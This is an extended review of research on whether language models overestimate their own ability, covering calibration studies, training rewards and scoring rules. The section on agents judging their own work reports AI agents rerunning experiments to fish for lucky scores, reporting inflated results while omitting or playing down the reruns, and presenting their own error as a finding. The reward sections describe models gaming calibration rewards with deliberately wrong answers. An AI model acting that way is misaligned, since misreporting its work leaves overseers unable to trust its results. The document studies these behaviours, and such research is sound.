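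If the explanation holds, better models should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the evidence is mixed. In Ghosh and Panday's data, the correlation between confidence and correctness was .01 for the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and .10 to .18 for the others. On the life-expectancy questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged .94 for the reasoning models and .48 for the rest, which at first seems to support the explanation.

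Those two groups, however, were nearly equal at the task itself. All but the smallest of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, and a perfect guesser would have scored 56.8%. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% and was 79.8% confident, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.0% and was 49.8% confident. So on this task, models with about the same skill at guessing ages differed greatly in how well they judged their guesses. A defender of the dual burden could reply that estimating a probability is itself a skill, and that the older, weaker models lacked it.

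Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested self-knowledge more directly by asking 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve particular problems, including scientific programming tasks. How often a model said yes was a poor predictor of how often it succeeded. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

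If models knew their own strengths, a model that says it can solve a problem should do better on it than one that says it can't. When Moran and Whiting compared models of similar accuracy, this advantage disappeared in every area except mathematics. On the programming tasks, the average judgment of all the models predicted the success of Meta's Llama 3.1-70B better than Llama's own repeated judgments did (.657 against .590, where .5 is chance).

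These results fit a single relationship between performance and confidence across all models better than a special deficit in weak ones. If weak and strong models judge difficulty by the same outward cues, such as question length, their confidence will be similar, and the weak ones will overestimate themselves more because they get fewer answers right.

Mathematics was an exception because, when Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. The researchers set this aside as computation, since they wanted to measure whether models can judge their abilities without using them. Solving first is still close to the dual burden, because a mistake in the model's method will spoil both its answer and its judgment of itself.

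### Training experiments

The Microsoft researchers proposed using training to test the metacognitive explanation. If training that makes a model better at a task also makes it better at judging its own answers, the two abilities probably share a source. The lesson in the 1999 Wason study followed the same logic. A model's makers can also train one ability and measure the other in a way nobody could with students.

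*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) comes closest to this experiment. Its researchers trained some models only to answer and others only to check their own answers. Training to answer did not improve checking to match, even on the same task. Training to check improved answering, often as much as training to answer did and sometimes more.

The dual-burden explanation predicts that training a model to answer better will also help it find its own mistakes, but this did not happen. One possible defence is that training removes the mistakes that are easiest to spot. The model could then become a better checker without finding a larger share of its own mistakes, because the remaining ones are subtler. Having the model check the same fixed set of answers before and after training would settle this.

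Two other studies trained models to answer correctly and measured their confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model. The table shows the model before and after training. Overconfidence is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in points, counting only the confidence levels at which the model was too sure. Sorting is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so .50 means the model's confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

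| Test | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of five tests) | 49.0% → 60.4% | 31 → 36 | .80 → .75 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 22.8% → 32.0% | 48 → 52 | .63 → .69 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 19.6% → 27.8% | 40 → 41 | .66 → .79 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 90.2% → 94.4% | 7 → 8 | .80 → .82 |

Overconfidence grew on all four rows, as Ma and colleagues emphasise. But on programming, the subject of the Microsoft study, the model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as the metacognitive explanation predicts. In mathematics it became worse. The confidence in the mathematics row is the probability the model gave to its own text. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence instead, its score for sorting right answers from wrong ones fell from .61 to .53, barely better than chance.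 Overconfidence also fell, from 43 points to 36, while accuracy rose by 11. A model that keeps claiming near-certainty will look less overconfident as its accuracy improves, even if it gets no better at judging its answers.

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same decline on mathematics with a different model. Accuracy rose steadily during training, but the model became less likely to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong answer to the same question. They attribute this to the training method, which makes the model surer of both right and wrong answers.

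Rewarding right answers is a problem for the proposed experiment because it teaches skill but also changes how much confidence the model shows. If the model's self-judgment fails to improve, the cause might be the reward and not a separation between skill and self-judgment. Ma and colleagues got much better self-judgment, with almost no loss of accuracy, when they rewarded confidence separately. The two abilities can evidently improve together, but improving one does not reliably improve the other.

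In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained only the self-judgment of ten models. They taught the models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a factual or arithmetic question right. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (.04). Afterwards the correlation was .73, even on topics left out of the training.

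Most of that improvement did not come from spotting errors. On medical and general science questions, the trained confidence followed the model's *consistency*, meaning how strongly it favoured one answer over the others, more closely than it followed accuracy. For one model on medical questions, confidence correlated .94 with consistency and .81 with accuracy. Consistency is usually a good clue, since a capable model often settles on the right answer, but when a model always picked the same wrong answer, its trained confidence was still high. Likewise, the eight students who applied one wrong method to every Wason puzzle were confident in their answers.

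Confidence followed accuracy itself only on questions close to the training data, such as other kinds of arithmetic. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a similar limit in models that interpret images. After training on records of its own accuracy, a model could state its overall accuracy on new kinds of task. But this training did not make it reliably better at predicting which kinds it would do badly on than training on another model's record did.

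## Whether language models hold inflated beliefs about their own ability

Jansen and colleagues described a person's prior belief by how high it is and how much evidence it takes to move it. Researchers can look for both in a language model. They ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task before it tries, then give it evidence, such as the results of earlier attempts, and see how far its estimate moves. If the model had an inflated prior, its first estimate would be too high and would come down slowly.

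The Microsoft researchers thought this explanation did not apply directly to models, and there is a reasonable case for that. A student's opinion of her logic comes from years of marks and comparisons with classmates. A language model ordinarily starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so it can't generalise from a run of successes. As far as anyone knows, it also has no self-esteem to protect, which was the motive Kim and colleagues tried to weaken by relabelling their visual puns. And when a model writes "90%", the number may just be what usually follows such a question in its training text.

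These objections apply to the human account of where an inflated belief comes from and what keeps it going, but Bayes' rule needs only a starting value and a weight, and training can set both. Moran and Whiting's 20 models differed mainly in how readily they answered that they could solve a problem, which looks a lot like a difference in starting values. The lack of memory may even make the starting value matter more, since a model with no record of a failure will start again from the same value, whereas a student who fails one exam can go into the next with a lower opinion of herself.

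### People and models on the same questions

The most direct comparison with people comes from *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). To get questions that were not in the models' training data, the researchers wrote a program that used logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. For example, if Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, then the statement that he won it is false. Five models answered 10,000 of these yes-or-no questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. People recruited online did the same for ten questions each, drawn from a subset of 2,000.

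| | Right answers | Average confidence | Overestimate, in points | Right when 100% confident | Confidence gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 | 43% | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 61% | 94% | 33 | 65% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 86% | 23 | 83% | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 | 80% | 2.57 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 86% | 2.77 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 | 81% | about 0.5 |

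People were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far less overconfident. They also used much more of the confidence scale. They rated their chance of being right as 50:50 for nearly 35% of their answers, while GPT-4o's ratings averaged 94% with a standard deviation of only 5 points.

The models' average confidence is the best evidence in the paper for something like a prior. Four of the five models averaged 94% or 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. GPT-3.5 got fewer than half the questions right but was as confident as models that got nearly twice as many right. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five times and got nearly identical results, so the high confidence was not an accident of one run.

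Sun and colleagues began from the possibility that models picked up their overconfidence from the people who wrote their training text, but they found two results that simple copying would not produce. The models were far more overconfident than the people in the study, and the two groups were unsure about different questions (the correlation between their average confidence on each question was only .08). It is still possible that people sound surer in writing than when a researcher asks them for a probability.

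### The confidence gradient

Sun and colleagues say that their results show a Dunning-Kruger effect, but their argument rests on the last column of the table rather than on the difference between weak and strong models. The *confidence gradient* is the number of points by which accuracy falls when stated confidence falls by one point:

accuracy = accuracy at 100% confidence − gradient × (100 − stated confidence)

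When GPT-4o said it was 100% sure, it was right about 80% of the time, so it was overconfident by 20 points. Its estimated accuracy fell by 2.57 points for each point its confidence dropped, so at 90% confidence it was right about 54% of the time and overconfident by 36 points. GPT-4o's overconfidence therefore grew as its confidence fell. People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, but their accuracy fell by only about 0.5 points for each point of confidence. At 90% confidence they were right about 76% of the time and overconfident by 14 points, and at 50% they were right 54% of the time, which is slightly underconfident.

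The researchers explain this by the limits of the training data. A person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may realise that she knows little about Roman history. But they argue that a model can only judge an answer against what it learned in training, so it can't tell what was missing. The less it knows about a subject, the worse this gets. This is close to Kruger and Dunning's dual burden, with missing training data in place of a missing rule. GPT-4o and o1 had the steepest gradients, from which Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger in more capable models.

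The gradient compares questions within one model, though, while the Dunning-Kruger effect compares weak performers with strong ones. A steep gradient also doesn't show poor insight. A perfect judge would have a gradient of 1. GPT-4o's gradient of 2.57 means that when its confidence dropped by 10 points, its chance of being right dropped by about 26, so a small change in its confidence was quite informative about its accuracy. Anyone who knew the formula could convert its "90%" into a 54% chance of being right. A model whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy would have a gradient of zero, and its overconfidence would shrink as its confidence fell, the pattern that Sun and colleagues count in people's favour.

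Every model was right more often when it was more confident, so the models had some warning of their errors. Confidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in whether an answer was right in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2, and 7% or 8% in the other three. The two least accurate models were therefore also the worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation predicts. This is better evidence for a Dunning-Kruger mechanism than the gradient is, although five models are very few.

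The steep gradient shows that the models kept their ratings in a narrow range at the top of the scale. A strong, high prior would cause this, because each question would shift the estimate only slightly. A habit of writing high numbers would also cause it. The study can't distinguish these explanations from poor insight, because the models rated their confidence after answering.

The "amplify human bias" in the title refers to a second experiment, in which people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also raised their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's stated confidence. A model's high default confidence can pass to its users, whatever causes it.

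### Before and after the attempt

To measure a prior, researchers have to ask for the model's estimate before it answers. But a model trained to reason may solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning before giving the estimate, as some of Moran and Whiting's models did. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) avoided this by turning the hidden reasoning off. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks, asked for the probability of success on each, and separately had the models attempt them.

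Every model overestimated its success rate before attempting the tasks, though most could tell, better than chance, which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in general capability, but the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. So all these models seem to overestimate themselves, but only some model families seem to show the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the less able overestimate themselves more.

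Two earlier studies compared estimates made before and after answering. Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and two co-workers gave people and chatbots trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures to interpret. According to Barkan and colleagues, the chatbots' estimates were typically about as accurate as people's or better. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions and compared the models with results from the psychology literature. They found that the models adjusted their confidence to question difficulty less than people do.

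Both studies also found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before. An inflated prior belief alone should not cause this. Suppose a model expects to get 80% of a set of questions right but gets 60%. If its only fault is the inflated expectation, working through the questions should lower its estimate towards 60% or leave it at 80%, not raise it to 85%. In people, taking a test often lowers the estimate, as it did for three of the four groups in the 2018 study of an empathy test.

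If the model's estimate rises after it answers, producing the answer must have raised it. One possible reason is that the model judges its answer from text that includes the answer, and a fluent explanation reads like the explanation of a right answer. Similarly, a student who follows a false grammar rule may still think her answers are right when she rereads her test. On this view, the model is overconfident before the attempt because its default estimate is too high, and it becomes more overconfident afterward because it checks its own work poorly.

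### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested how firmly models hold their priors by offering each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. The model earned a dollar for completing a task and lost a dollar for failing it. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to do the task, and it learned whether it had succeeded. All the earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so here the model could see its own history.

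The researchers ran 512 series of contracts, choosing the tasks for each model so that it could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, as would one that declined them all. A model that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract.

Every model went on predicting that it would succeed more than half the time, even though it was failing half the time. This sounds like a refusal to learn, but a sensible reasoner would do it too. Imagine a model that starts out expecting to succeed 80% of the time and then sees four successes and four failures. The table applies the same rule as the earlier example of a student and her logic test:

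estimate = (weight × 0.8 + 4) ÷ (weight + 8)

| Weight of the prior, in past tasks | Estimate after four successes and four failures |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 78% |

All four estimates are still above 50%, so we learn little from the models staying overconfident. How much their estimates moved is more informative, and this varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, which under this rule would require a prior as strong as the evidence from a hundred tasks or more. Only a great deal of experience could justify such a firm belief, and that much experience should have made the belief more accurate to begin with. It is probably more natural to say that the results had little influence on the number GPT-4.1 gave.

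Models changed which contracts they accepted much more than they changed their estimates. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and it roughly broke even. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also greatly increased their profits. Among the larger models, the more capable ones tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

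The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since they got only slightly better at picking out the tasks they could do. Feedback had a similar effect on Krajč's students in the Prague quiz.

Sonnet 3.5's behaviour makes it unclear what its stated probability of success measures. If *p* is the chance of success, a contract is worth 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so a model that believed it had a 70% chance should expect to make 40 cents and should usually accept. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models are averse to risk and that their decisions are roughly rational given their stated probabilities. They also found that a model's stated confidence strongly predicts whether it accepts. But the results would look much the same if a model kept writing high numbers out of habit while its decisions took more account of its failures. In that case, asking for a percentage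 would exaggerate how firmly the model holds its prior.

### Estimates during a long task

The third experiment is harder to reconcile with an inflated prior. Ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real faults in existing programs. Each model could take up to 70 steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and after every step it estimated its chance of succeeding. The repairs were too long to complete in hidden reasoning, so the researchers could include reasoning models with reasoning switched on.

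Barkan and colleagues expected the models' estimates to improve with more information about each task, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. This counts against theories in which the least able performers are the least likely to lower a high opinion of themselves. Reasoning models' estimates were no better than the other models', and in some cases worse.

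The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks the models went on to solve, so at first the estimates became better at separating successes from failures. But they also rose slowly on tasks the models went on to fail, and by the late steps they separated the two less well than at the start.

The failing work seems to have raised the models' estimates of their own success. If the estimates had started too high, they would have fallen as bad signs accumulated. A half-finished repair gives a model many small signs of progress, such as finding the file or getting the code to run, and the repair looks the same whether or not it fixes the right fault. Several Sonnet models judged themselves much more accurately when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted. So they had some of the information they needed, but they hadn't used it in their running estimates.

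The newest models in this study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and Sun and colleagues' models are older. Evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 comes mostly from watching them do real work rather than asking them for probabilities.

### Agents that judge their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published several such tests in October and November 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one in which two agents had to invent a method for training language models. Owen and Bye compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither agent had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

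Both agents suggested in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had run almost the same training over and over so that one run would come out well by luck, and had reported the good scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also overstated how new their methods were and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

It is doubtful that this is a case of a weak performer overrating itself, because the agents' own records show that both had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model in training. An agent that reports a score it knows to be inflated has not misjudged its ability. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherence, and only confusion would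 bear on the Dunning-Kruger effect.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) describes a clearer case of misjudgement. Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models the kinds of work that Epoch's staff do. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

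The agent seems to have missed its own mistake, which made the result look like a discovery. Someone who knew how much room those models needed would have set a higher limit and understood what the empty answers meant. This fits the dual burden, though an agent that simply never checked the empty answers would have written the same report. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two best models in the test, scoring 65% of what Epoch expects of an employee, so the case doesn't show that weaker models make this mistake more often.

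Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of ability. There is also some evidence that models don't judge their own work fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work than less advanced ones, and were sometimes more so.

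An inflated belief could explain models' preference for their own work only if they could recognise that work or were told which it was. A model may also simply favour the style and level of detail that it produces itself, whoever it believes the author to be. The standard that led it to write a cluttered report would also lead it to rate one highly. Researchers could separate these explanations by hiding who wrote each text, or by labelling a person's work as the model's. If the model preferred whatever was labelled as its own, the cause would be something like a belief about its own ability. If it preferred its own text regardless of the label, the cause would be its standards, and the metacognitive explanation would fit better.

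If poor judgment of one's own work came only from a lack of skill, the more advanced of the 20 models should have shown less bias. A model's default tendency to judge its own work favourably could persist however much the model improved at the task, unless its developers targeted that tendency in training.

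## Rewards for guessing and rewards for accurate confidence in machine training

Economists suspected that people in the human studies judged themselves badly because nobody paid them to judge well. The Microsoft researchers who tested code models thought this explanation did not apply directly to machines. Money does not motivate a model, but developers do reward models in another way. During reinforcement learning, a program scores each answer, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. So we can ask about models, as about people, whether they are rewarded for judging themselves accurately.

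### Why a guess costs nothing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that admitting ignorance scores nothing on most of the tests that developers care about. (To hallucinate is to state a plausible falsehood with confidence.) These tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model whose answer has a chance *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

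OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose and tune models by such scores, so they tend to favor models that guess. Models start giving false answers earlier in training, when they learn to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

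This argument explains why models answer when they are unsure, but a guess isn't necessarily a misjudgment. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam usually knows she is guessing. To account for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the argument must also explain why a model that is guessing would state 95% confidence. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't favor stating 95% over 30%, because every stated confidence earns the same score. Economists called judgments made under these conditions in the human studies "cheap talk."

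### The penalty that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. Then:

average score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

"I don't know" still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if its average score is above 0, which requires the penalty *L* to be less than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A developer who wants answers only when the chance of being right is above a threshold *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

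For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with a 75% chance of being right averages zero points by answering, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. With an 80% chance it gains 0.2 points on average, and with a 60% chance it loses 0.6. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Some human exams have also penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

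If each wrong answer lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. A model that declined every question would score 0, beating both. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious of the two, was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted.

### Telling models the stakes

Neither model was told about a penalty, so that comparison is a little unfair. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in each question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their paper, published in *Nature*, tested this on four models from 2025 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The net score in the table is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, so each wrong answer has a penalty of 1 point.

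| Model | Right answers, no instructions | Net score, no instructions | Net score, stakes stated | Net score, stakes stated and answers compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

All four models did better when the question stated the stakes, and they declined more questions as the stakes rose. But they still answered too many, and at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

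For the last column, the researchers had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. This raised every score, so the models' inconsistency contained information about their errors that they had not used. The check can't detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer twice.

Telling a model the stakes is the closest machine equivalent of offering a student money for an accurate estimate. It can change how the model uses whatever sense of its own accuracy it already has, but it doesn't change the model itself. The fix is also somewhat artificial, since people using a chatbot rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be.

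### A score that rewards honesty

Training can reward the stated confidence directly, but it needs a formula that gives the highest reward for reporting confidence honestly. Some obvious formulas don't, such as Bröder and colleagues' payment rule, which rewarded people for exaggerating.

A formula that does reward honesty comes from Glenn Brier's 1950 work on checking forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

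score = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

Suppose the true chance of being right is 60%.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, *c*, equals the true chance of being right, *p*. The average is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², and only the last term depends on *c*. If the true chance is 60%, stating 90% lowers the average score by 0.3², or 0.09. Statisticians use the term "proper scoring rules" for formulas that give the highest average score for honest confidence.

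### Models that give up

If training rewards only this score, a model can get a perfect 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding only calibration this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its calibration was perfect, but its accuracy fell to zero.

Their solution was to add a point for a right answer:

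reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

A model that states its confidence honestly now gets an average reward of *p*², which rises with its chance of being correct, and a deliberately wrong answer gets nothing. But if the confidence part of the reward counts double, an honest model averages *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On any question it would probably get wrong, the model then gets a higher average reward by deliberately answering wrong.

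Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with this doubled version. They tested it on questions about a set of passages, with relevant passages removed for some questions. Its accuracy was 53% on easy questions, 23% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones, while a model rewarded only for right answers scored 63%, 43% and 21%. Models trained with such faulty rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled reward did no harm on one set of mathematics problems, but on another accuracy fell almost to zero.

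If a model gave up mostly on hard questions, it would look well calibrated where it is weak, but only because it had stopped trying there. This would shrink the Dunning-Kruger pattern, so calibration results mean little without accuracy figures.

Tan and colleagues also proved that rewards like Damani and colleagues' are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Stating 60% confidence amounts to accepting every test whose threshold is below 60% and declining the rest. Adding up the points from all those tests, with a weight of 2(1 − *t*) for a test with threshold *t*, gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

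### Results where the model is weak

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They rewarded one version only for right answers, as is usual. Another version wrote an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its level of confidence, and received the combined reward.

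On the original HotpotQA questions, with no paragraphs removed, the two versions were about equally accurate (63.0% and 62.1%), but their calibration errors were 37 points and 3 points. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, after sorting the answers into groups by confidence. It doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The next table shows six tests that were not part of the training, ordered from the model's weakest to its strongest.

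| Test | Rewarded for right answers: accuracy | Calibration error | Rewarded for calibration too: accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 88 | 12.1% | 34 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 38.6% | 61 | 45.4% | 19 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 60 | 41.5% | 16 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.2% | 38 | 60.8% | 6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 20 | 86.3% | 20 |
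| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 90.8% | 9 | 91.3% | 30 |

In the columns for the ordinary reward, accuracy and error add up to 100 on every test, apart from rounding. The model must have stated very close to 100% confidence every time, so its overconfidence was the share of questions it got wrong. Its confidence forms a flat line, like that of the example model that always gives 85%, but higher.

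Training with the combined reward reduced overconfidence from 88 points to 34 on SimpleQA, where the model was weakest, and the model did not give up on those questions. But on CommonsenseQA, where it was strongest, the error grew from 9 points to 30. The model must have become underconfident there, because it got 91% of its answers right and so had little room for overconfidence. These figures imply an average confidence of about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Confidence was therefore about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA while accuracy was 79 points higher, a slope of about 0.2. Students' guesses on the psychology exam that Ehrlinger and colleagues studied had the same slope.

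In these new areas, the reward lowered the model's confidence overall much more than it changed the slope of the line. The model was right about 44% of the time on questions like its training questions, which had paragraphs missing, and this may be why its confidence stayed near the middle of the scale on other subjects. The Dunning-Kruger effect became smaller, but the model still overestimated itself most where it did worst, and it now underestimated itself where it did best, as the top students did in the 1999 study.

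OpenAI's post on hallucination argues that it can be easier for a weaker model to recognize its limits. A model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that can read a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kruger and Dunning made much the same point about Slovenian proverbs. This doesn't seem to hold for SimpleQA, perhaps because a question about an obscure prize looks like thousands of questions the model can answer.

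### An instruction compared with a training reward

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of asking the model to think about its uncertainty. The table gives the calibration error for each combination.

| Version | HotpotQA | Average of the six new tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 37 | 46 |
| The same model, told to analyse its uncertainty | 34 | 39 |
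| Rewarded for calibration, told to skip the analysis | 9 | 26 |
| Rewarded for calibration, with the analysis | 3 | 21 |

Telling the ordinary model to reflect reduced its error by 3 points on HotpotQA and 7 on the new tests. The training reward reduced error far more, even when the model skipped the analysis.

The incentives in the human and machine studies differ mainly in what they can change. The $100 that Ehrlinger and colleagues offered after the test could change little beyond the number students reported. A training reward acts on the system that produces the number, over thousands of questions with immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. It therefore resembles years of practice with accurate marks more than a prize, and a fair human comparison would be the experiments on feedback.

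The comparison is also the best support for the incentive explanation in either people or machines. A model whose reward ignored confidence was badly overconfident, and adding confidence to the reward removed much of the overconfidence. But Qwen2.5-7B was already overconfident before any of this training, so the missing incentive may not have been the original cause. The model's average error on the six new tests was 40 points at the start, and ordinary training only raised it to 46.

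### Whether the models gained any insight

A model can reduce its calibration error without learning to recognise a single mistake. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, but always states 100% confidence. Under Brier's formula, it loses an average of 0.25 points per question more than it would by stating the true chances. If it learns to state 60% every time, its calibration error falls to zero and the extra loss falls to 0.09, which it can reduce further only by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart.

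For this reason, researchers also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the same score as Ma and colleagues, where .50 is no better than chance. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran Damani and colleagues' method and measured both. The next table combines the two groups' results on tests outside the training area, although the groups used different sets of tests. Each cell gives the figure before training, after ordinary training and after training with the combined reward.

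| Study | Model | Trained on | Calibration error | Sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 40; 46; 21 | .54; .50; .68 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 45; 49; 25 | .53; .52; .60 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 48; 48; 20 | .56; .53; .65 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 28; 29; 17 | .59; .62; .71 |
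| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 49; 60; 20 | .53; .50; .57 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 49; 50; 20 | .53; .50; .54 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 34; 48; 22 | .65; .55; .66 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 44; 53; 28 | .61; .52; .64 |

Calibration error in untrained areas fell substantially in all eight rows, a solid result at least for models this small. The gain in insight is much less certain. Damani and colleagues found that sorting improved by .07 to .14 over the untrained model, while Lee and Lee found a gain of only .01 to .04. In Lee and Lee's runs with Qwen3-8B and Llama-8B, ordinary training had reduced sorting almost to chance, and the combined reward mainly restored the models' earlier ability.

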